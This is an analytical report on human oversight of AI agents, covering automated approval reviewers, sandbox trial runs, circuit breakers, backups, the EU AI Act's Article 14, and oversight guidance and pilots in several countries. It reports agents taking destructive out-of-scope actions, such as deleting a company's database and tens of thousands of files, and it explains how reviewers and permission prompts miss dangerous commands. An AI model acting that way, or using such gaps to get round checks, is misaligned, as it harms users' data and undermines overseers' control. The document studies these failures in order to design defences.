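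Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 37% of the within-scope actions, so it hardly distinguished them from out-of-scope ones. The sample is small and the tasks are deliberately difficult. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have checked actions against them, though a cautious one might have asked.

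### Running the command before approving it

A reviewer that reads only the command can also misjudge it, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with network access blocked, and records which files changed and what the command tried to send out. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

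In one test, a user asks for a routine database update, but the update tool also deletes three tables. Claude Code's own reviewer allowed the command. Caper ran it, found that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the safe part of the update.

Across 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 62.7% ended in harm with Claude Code's reviewer. Replacing that reviewer with Caper, while keeping the same agent and reviewing model, reduced this to 6.9%. Caper wrongly blocked 2% of 102 matching harmless tasks. A model that had to predict a command's effects from the files, instead of observing them, prevented about as much harm but blocked 62% of the harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues tested their own system and ran each task only once, but these gaps are too large to be chance.

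Observing the effects also takes little time or money. The snapshot and trial run added about half a second to each approved command, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The main limitation is that a snapshot covers only the agent's own sandbox. The PocketOS database was on another company's servers, so Caper would have recorded an attempted connection but not what the command would do on those servers.

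### Delays and circuit breakers

An enforced delay between a request and its effect works only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends, so its length should depend on how long people take to notice. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose founder found the problem within ten minutes. The same delay would not help an office manager who discovers three years later that some contracts are missing, unless the system also sent a message listing what it was about to delete.

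How disruptive a delay is depends on the action. Holding an email for a minute is little trouble and gives the sender a chance to spot a wrong attachment. Holding every payment for two days could upset suppliers, and a company that has promised to erase a customer's data may not be free to keep it longer.

Stock exchanges use a different kind of pause, a circuit breaker triggered by a measurable number. In the United States, trading normally halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. Nobody has to decide first whether the sales are mistaken. An equivalent for agents would count effects such as files deleted or money spent, and stop the agent until a person has checked. The developer who lost 48,000 files expected about 7,300 deletions. A breaker set at 8,000 would have prevented more than 47,000 of the script's 55,550 deletions. The threshold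 is hard to choose, because one that is too low interrupts legitimate work and teaches people to dismiss the alarm.

Claude Code has a similar pause after three or 20 blocks, but it can't replace a threshold on damage because it counts refusals instead of effects. If the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful action, the count doesn't rise. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, independently each time. An agent that proposes three in a row then has a 43% chance of getting at least one through before the pause. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts at the same goal resemble one another and the reviewer's mistakes won't be fully independent.

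### Backups, undo and logs

Backups can make a deletion reversible even when it happens too fast for anyone to stop. To be reliable, a backup has to be stored somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach. PocketOS's ordinary backups disappeared along with the database, but Railway's separate ones saved the company. A backup also has to keep older versions, because a copy that updates itself will soon copy the deletion too, and somebody has to practise restoring it. Even with a good backup, a company loses whatever changed since the last copy, which is twelve hours of work on average if it makes one every midnight.

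An undo function is quicker than a backup, but someone has to decide to use it. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that shows an agent a summary of its changes after each command so that the agent can reverse them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 tasks with hidden harm. Of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. In normal use, a person would also review the changes before they become permanent. On a second set of tasks, which included leaked passwords, YoloFS ended with slightly more harm than no safeguard (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can take back a leaked password.

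Logs help people work out what to restore, as long as the agent can't alter them. Claude Code's reviewer now blocks attempts to write to the records of past sessions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log, because the two may differ.

### Deciding in advance

Most of these safeguards depend on someone deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that this should become a main form of oversight, because a good moment to intervene may never come. Checking every action defeats the purpose of delegating the work, while checking the overall pattern happens after the harm. In the paper's example, an agent manages a researcher's calendar and declines meetings for sensible reasons. It becomes clear only after a week that the agent has mostly turned away students,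 whom the researcher has a duty to supervise.

Under anticipatory oversight, the researcher would write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It states the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the values to weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions under which the agent must hand control back to a person. After each run, the researcher reviews what happened and revises the agenda. Approval and interruption remain, but the agenda determines when they happen.

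Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that deciding in advance can work. To each request, they added one sentence specifying whose files the agent could touch, for which project and in which environment. On the 132 actions that had broken unstated rules, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks became rarer. When the agents started the tasks afresh with these sentences, they took no out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs. This was an ideal case, however, because the researchers derived the sentences from an answer key. Real users don't have one, and they leave out rules because they don't think of them.

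An agenda can deal with an unforeseen situation in three ways, each with a weakness. It can forbid everything it doesn't mention, which is safe but stops a lot of useful work. It can state a general value, such as "never risk customer data", but then a model has to recognise that an unfamiliar command puts customer data at risk. Or it can require the agent to stop when something is new or uncertain. At PocketOS, a rule to stop whenever a task needs a credential that nobody supplied would have prevented the deletion, even if the rule's author knew nothing about volumes. A program can enforce such a rule, and it covers surprises, but not every danger has such a clear warning sign.

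When the agenda fails, Baum and colleagues mainly address who is responsible. They argue that the person who set the agent to work owes those harmed an explanation, even if that person wasn't at fault. This may encourage people to write better agendas, but it doesn't restore a lost database. They also acknowledge that written agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. They hold that nobody should deploy the technology for high-risk work until it can make an agent follow its agenda in a way that people can inspect and correct.

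An agent that hands back control also needs someone to hand it to. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate service that decides when to involve a person, whom to ask, what to ask and through which channel. A payment question could then go to a finance manager's phone instead of a window that nobody has open. The paper also suggests that repeated approvals may show a decision is safe to automate. This is riskier, because Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and almost everything would qualify by that measure.

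### Keeping people able to judge

Someone still has to write the rules and answer the remaining questions. Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and human attention, and four of these remedies most directly address the weaknesses of permission prompts.

One protection is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person then reviews all the changes together. This reduces interruptions and makes related actions easier to understand. But it protects against irreversible actions only if the changes stay in a sandbox or staging area until the review.

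Another safeguard is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, so that the proposal can't anchor their judgement. An office manager might list the kinds of files the company must keep before the agent suggests what to delete. This requires no technical knowledge and could well have saved the forty contracts, but it takes time, so it makes sense only for important decisions.

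Planted errors test whether an overseer is still paying attention. A company could give an overseer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors may also help by making bad requests less rare. If a user sees 100 requests a day and a truly dangerous one every 20 working days, adding two planted errors a day raises the share of bad requests from one in 2,000 to about one in 50. But people may start to assume that every alarming request is a test. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

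Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with an agent and working without one. It relieves fatigue and preserves skill, but employers have to pay for the slower work, and someone who takes over halfway through a run knows less about it.

Mitchell and colleagues report no trials of these remedies on people overseeing agents. Planted errors are the closest to having been tested. Anthropic's tester study used them to reveal inattention but didn't test whether they reduce it. The other three remedies are reasonable inferences from other kinds of work.

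### Does an automated reviewer leave people further out?

An automated reviewer makes decisions that a person used to make, and it may misunderstand the same things as the agent. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Code's agent and reviewer were both Claude models, and Qwen Code used one model for both jobs. The results don't suggest that switching to a different reviewing model solves this. Stronger reviewing models missed no fewer out-of-scope actions in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete its review and the program treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

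The main weakness that agents and reviewers share therefore seems to be missing information. If neither has been given the rule about keeping contracts, both will approve deleting them, whichever companies trained the models. A person may know the rule, which is the best argument for keeping one involved. Anthropic's tester study doesn't refute this argument, because anyone who understood the planted commands could see that they were dangerous. The study shows that the reviewer recognises bad commands much better than a typical user does, but not that it can replace a manager's knowledge of the business.

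The worry about distance is also partly justified, because a user who sees a prompt only after repeated blocks has probably lost track of what the agent is doing. But a user who clicks through a hundred prompts a day has often lost track too, and catches far fewer problems than the reviewer does.

Users can also keep some decisions for themselves. In auto mode, an ask rule still brings up a permission prompt for any action it covers. One Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. A company could leave routine commands to the reviewer and require a person's approval for every deletion on its live servers. At PocketOS, this rule would have produced one prompt about deleting a volume, and the staff might have had few others to answer that day.

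## What do laws and proposed rules ask of human oversight?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight, would rarely require a company to have a person approve every deletion on its live servers, though the company can choose to. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it won't apply before December 2027. Where it does apply, people must be able to understand, override and stop a system, which is hard to arrange for an agent that finishes its work in minutes. Official guidance written for agents covers more of them, but much of it is voluntary or preliminary.

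### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act has no separate rules for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them. The Act requires human oversight only if an agent is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent can qualify as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

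*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. Agents that screen CVs or assess creditworthiness are high-risk, while coding agents and ordinary customer-service agents usually aren't. The office manager's server agent would therefore fall outside Article 14, and the coding agents that deleted PocketOS's database and the 48,000 files most likely would too.

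Other EU laws fill only part of this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software against attackers. The revised product liability rules, which take effect in late 2026, can make a producer pay after defective software causes damage. But for agents that are pure software and not high-risk, Nannini and colleagues find no EU law that requires them to be safe for people in normal use before they go on sale.

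Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, mostly classify their own products, and no regulator has to approve the result first. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Act was still a draft then, so the share may be lower now. Hard cases remain, such as an agent that trains a company's staff on the job, which may or may not count as vocational education. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation before the high-risk rules had taken effect.

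Those rules were due to apply to the eight listed areas from 2 August 2026. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14, whose wording did not change, now applies from 2 December 2027 in the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues say a key reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, arrived late.

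### Article 14 and an agent that acts forty times a second

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* begins with design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
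- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve an action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

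Suppose a large employer uses an agent to screen 12,000 job applications. The agent processes 40 a second and emails each rejection immediately, so it finishes in five minutes. It has also adopted a bad rule of rejecting anyone with a recent gap in employment, including people who took parental leave.

| The overseer's task | How far it works at 40 decisions a second |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Training before the run can provide the understanding. Monitoring works through totals and alarms, such as the rejection rate for each group |
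| Remain aware of automation bias | Possible at any speed, but an overseer can know about the bias and still have it |
| Interpret the output | Possible for a sample of applications, probably after the run |
| Override or reverse | Overriding requires a gap between the decision and the email. Reversal works only while the job is still open |
| Stop | The button may work perfectly, but an overseer who takes a minute to press it has let through 2,400 applications |

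Stopping the run may also fail to bring it to a "safe state". If the overseer stops it after a minute, some applicants have already received rejections under a faulty rule and 9,600 haven't been considered. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a rollback needs a clearly defined state to return to, which may not exist after irreversible actions. They add that a kill switch triggered by particular events works only if somebody foresaw those events. In their view, Article 14 naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing it is feasible.

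They are right about the agent as described, but speed is only part of the problem, because the agent also emails rejections immediately. The employer could let it screen at full speed and hold every rejection until the next day. A recruiter would then have time to check the totals, read a sample and cancel the batch, and stopping the agent halfway would leave everyone's application open. Article 14 can be read as requiring this delay, since the provider has to design for effective oversight and immediate emails make that impossible. A provider could disagree by citing the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate", and no court can settle the question until the article applies.

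For actions that can't wait a day, a provider might rely on an automated reviewer like the one in Claude Code. The article allows such technical measures but requires overseers to be "natural persons", so a reviewing model can assist a human overseer but can't be one. The law is stricter here than the autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues, on which the "user" who approves an action may be another AI.

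An employer could also try to comply by sending all 12,000 decisions to a recruiter. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that routing every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. A recruiter who clicks through thousands of decisions arguably doesn't satisfy the letter either, because the article requires *effective* oversight and names automation bias as something to guard against.

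Baum and colleagues defend a different route to compliance, in which the overseer sets the agent's limits and values before the run and inspects the results afterwards. They match parts of this approach to the abilities in Article 14: records that people can compare with those limits and values help with monitoring, and tripwires that return control to a person help with overriding and stopping the agent. They don't match any part to automation bias. This gap matters because someone who inspects a week of an agent's work in one sitting may accept the agent's account of it as readily as a tired user accepts a prompt.

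### Who has to make the oversight work

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or specifies those the deployer must carry out. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise.

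Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap in this arrangement. A provider might specify that a recruiter should check a sample of rejections every day, but they don't think the deployer's general duty to follow instructions clearly extends to setting up complex oversight. Baum and colleagues read the same duty more broadly. Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions, which could include writing detailed limits for an agent. The broader reading makes more sense of the law, because requiring the provider to specify a safeguard is of little use if the deployer may ignore it. But a company that wants to spend as little as possible on oversight could argue for the narrower reading.

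Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can become its provider and take on a provider's much heavier duties. Baum and colleagues say it is an open question whether a deployer who writes an agent's limits and values has made such a modification. If so, the law would discourage deployers from doing the work that makes oversight possible.

The company that trained the underlying model may be neither the agent's provider nor its deployer. The provider needs to know how the model behaves in order to explain its limits to an overseer, but Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's disclosure duties for model companies too vague to guarantee that the provider gets this information. Nannini and colleagues hold that agents whose behaviour changes during use in ways that nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

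### European guidance on agents

The Commission's page on agents explains which parts of the Act could apply to them. Since 2 August 2026, these have included transparency rules for agents that interact with people. The page doesn't explain how a person should oversee a fast agent, and it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Gardhouse and colleagues note that the industry code of practice for general-purpose models lists a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, but gives no specific measures such as emergency stops.

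Data protection authorities have moved faster, and their rules already apply to any agent that handles personal data. In February 2026, Spain's AEPD published 71 pages of guidance on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues' summary, an organisation that deploys an agent stays legally responsible for what the agent does with personal data, however independently it acts. The Dutch authority issued a similar warning that month.

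The AEPD also adopted a test known as the "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of the following:

- processing input from sources that nobody has vetted
- access to sensitive data
- autonomous action that affects people.

The idea comes from Simon Willison, who identified a similar combination of properties that lets attackers steal data through planted instructions. The rule is easy to apply. Summer Yue's email agent had all three properties, since anyone can send an email, an inbox contains private information, and the agent could delete messages. Removing any one of the three would let the agent satisfy the rule without human oversight.

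The rule mainly addresses hijacking, though, and would not have covered some of the accidents, such as the one at PocketOS, where no stranger misled the agent. When all three properties are present, it calls for human oversight but doesn't specify whether a permission prompt is enough.

### Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom

Singapore launched a framework for agents on 22 January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first comprehensive guide of its kind. (MDDI is the country's digital ministry.) It recommends that an organisation do four things:

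- choose suitable uses, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data
- define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve
- test the agent and control which services it can reach
- inform and train the people who use it.

Unlike Article 14, this advice applies to the office manager. The company would restrict the agent to certain folders, make deletion a checkpoint and teach the manager what to look for before approving a deletion. The advice sensibly puts limits on access first, since they still protect the company if the approvals fail. MDDI also warns that automation bias can grow after a system has performed reliably, which is when a company is most likely to drop its checkpoints.

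The framework is weakened by being voluntary and by letting each organisation decide which checkpoints are significant. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations nonetheless remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore can also revise guidance quickly, whereas the EU needed an amending law just to change a date. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) had reached version 1.5 by May and was updated again in June.

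The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, issued a request for information on AI agents in January 2026. Such a request collects views from companies and researchers and imposes no duties. The Pentagon's call for "appropriate levels" of human judgment is firmer, but it concerns weapons.

The British government has made the most sweeping demand. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles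 to come before a British AI bill.

"Always keep control" could mean several things. If it means that a person must approve each action, millions of people break the principle whenever they run a coding agent in auto mode. If it means that somebody must be able to switch the system off, PocketOS met that requirement even during the nine seconds in which it lost its database. It might also refer to society's control over the development of AI, since Burnham's stated worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A government could keep that kind of control without regulating office agents at all. To become a rule, the principle would need to specify who must have control, over which decisions, and how quickly they must be able to use it.

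### Utah's acne prescriptions

The US state of Utah has a much more specific plan. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the state will withdraw the physician in stages. The last column below is a suggestion, not part of Utah's plan.

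| Patients | What the physician does | What a mistake can do first | Evidence that should allow the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Nothing, if the physician notices it | Physicians who haven't seen the AI's choice usually make the same one |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may have started the treatment | Follow-up shows no more harm than under ordinary care, and reviews happen soon enough to help |
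| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | It may never come to light | Stable results in the sample, with a return to full review if they worsen |

The pilot has a sound basis. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so even a bad error has limited effects. Acne is common and rarely urgent, and the pilot helps patients who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment or never make one. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

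The use of patient numbers as thresholds is doubtful. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). An AI that gets 1% of prescriptions wrong has a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, which is much more reassuring.

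Those figures hold only if the physician notices every error. A physician who sees the AI's proposal first is likely to lean towards it, and one who catches only half of the errors could find none in the first 100 cases even if the true error rate were almost 6%. Utah could measure how often physicians miss errors by having them prescribe for some patients before they see the AI's choice, or by planting a few wrong prescriptions among the real ones. The first 100 cases also provide little evidence about uncommon patients. For example, doctors generally avoid retinoids, a family of topical acne drugs, during pregnancy. If the list includes retinoids and 2% of patients are pregnant, only about two of the first 100 cases will test whether the AI avoids prescribing them during pregnancy.

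The pilot needs to specify how many prescriptions the physician checks each week. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and 1% are wrong. The physician has about an 18% chance of finding an error in any given week, so finding the first one takes five and a half weeks on average. By then, about 11 patients have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners, so success in this pilot would be weak evidence that the same schedule is adequate for riskier drugs.

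The plan would be safer if the count started again whenever Nolla Health replaces the underlying model, because the first 500 patients tested a different system. It would also be safer to compare the AI's error rate with physicians' own. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time is an improvement if doctors are wrong 3% of the time, but it is worse if they are wrong only 0.2% of the time.

According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that suggests diagnoses counts as a medical device in the EU, so a similar service would probably come under Article 14 in August 2028. The final stage might well comply, since the article requires oversight in proportion to risk and doesn't require a physician to see each prescription.

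### Certificates for autonomy

Utah approved one product for one purpose. Feng and colleagues propose something more general, a certificate that states the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. It would work like this:

1. The developer gives a working copy of the agent to an outside body, together with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
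2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, it issues a certificate, which other developers and their agents can read.
4. The developer renews the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools, prompts or surroundings change. Minor updates could go through faster.

The outside body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The certificate would help developers decide which agents to combine. For example, a team of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would be waiting for instructions.

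The proposal assumes that a given agent in a given setting has a stable maximum level of autonomy, and that outsiders can test for it. Anthropic gives a reason to doubt this when it says that autonomy in practice depends jointly on the model, the user and the product's design, which tests before release can't fully capture. One user may approve a coding agent's actions while another lets the same agent run unattended. Feng and colleagues could reply that a certificate sets a ceiling and doesn't predict typical use, but then any product with an auto-approve setting would have a ceiling near the top of the scale, which buyers could have guessed without a certificate.

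Certificates would be more informative for agents with locked settings. A hospital could require a version that cannot act without a clinician's approval, and an outside body could verify that no setting removes this requirement. Renewing certificates would still be a burden because developers constantly update their agents. Inspecting an agent's code, as Cihon and colleagues do, might be a simpler check between full tests. A company that developers pay to certify their agents would also have an incentive to be lenient.

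Even a correct certificate can understate an agent's risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that fails alone but succeeds once its user gives a simple approval, and they consider the two about equally risky. Since users approve almost everything, a level 4 certificate should not reassure anyone unless it also covers how the approvals work.

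### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop agents at the top of the autonomy scale, which implies that a certificate is the wrong tool for them. They reason that the language models inside agents make mistakes that look correct, and that these mistakes build on one another as an agent takes more steps without a person. An agent that can write and run any code could also override whatever human control remains. The risks therefore increase as the user gives up more control, and the worst of them threaten human life. They conclude that developers should stop at semi-autonomous agents, which keep many of the benefits at a lower risk.

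The evidence is a structured review of statements about agents rather than a measurement. Mitchell and colleagues collected the statements from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks by the values they affect. The result is mixed for some values, since more autonomy makes an agent both more helpful and more likely to replace workers. For accuracy and consistency they see mainly growing risks, though they concede that people are also inconsistent because of mood, hunger or lack of sleep. All four worked at Hugging Face, which had no obvious commercial reason to want fewer agents.

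The claim that risk rises with autonomy is convincing if everything else stays the same. An agent with full access to a live database is more dangerous without permission prompts, even if only slightly. But developers who remove the person usually change other things too. An agent that runs unattended in a sandbox can do less damage than a supervised one with the company's passwords, which is why Feng and colleagues make an exception for level 5 agents in a sandbox. The comparison between Claude Code's automated reviewer and human testers also suggests that more autonomy need not mean more risk, since the users who gave up control had been exercising very little of it.

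Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably reply that a sandbox and a reviewer are constraints, and that they object to agents *without* constraints. That reply relies on the narrower of their two definitions of full autonomy, under which their position loses most of its practical force, because few companies sell agents with no constraints at all. The broader definition covers any agent that writes and runs new code, so under it the argument counts against every major coding agent, including those that ask for approval before each command. Anyone who wanted to turn the argument into law would have to choose between the two definitions, and neither singles out the agents that caused the accidents of 2026, which had some constraints but not the ones that would have helped.

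### Should a law require approval of every action?

Anthropic takes almost the opposite position. In February 2026 it advised policymakers not to require people to approve every action, because such a requirement would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. It also recommends that developers monitor agents after release, train models to recognise their own uncertainty and give users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing.

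The argument depends on experienced users moving from approving actions to watching and interrupting, and on most actions carrying little risk. On the second point, only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and up to 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells agents and mandatory prompts would make them slower and less attractive. The later finding that testers approved most dangerous commands supports its case against universal approval, but that finding is also Anthropic's.

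Hardly anyone has adopted the rule that Anthropic argues against. Apart from its provision on biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act already does roughly what Anthropic wants, since it requires that people be *able* to intervene. It is hard to check whether a system meets this standard, though easy to claim that it does. Anthropic's data show how often users interrupt, but not whether they do so in time. The company also admits that the shift towards watching may be slower outside software, in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A regulator who adopted the standard would need a measurable version, such as one that compares how long an overseer takes to stop a harmful run in a drill with how long the agent needs to do serious damage.

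A law could also require approval only for irreversible actions, which are just 0.8% of the total by Anthropic's figures, though Anthropic doesn't discuss this compromise. A run of 100 actions would produce less than one prompt on average, so users would rarely be interrupted and would have less reason to stop reading the prompts. Anthropic could object that it is too early to fix any pattern of interaction in law. It could also object, more strongly, that an agent's developer would have to identify irreversible actions reliably. The command that PocketOS's agent sent would have been harmless if the disk had held only test data, so only someone who knew what was on the disk could have classified the command correctly. A cautious rule would treat every deletion as irreversible until somebody has confirmed that a separate backup exists.
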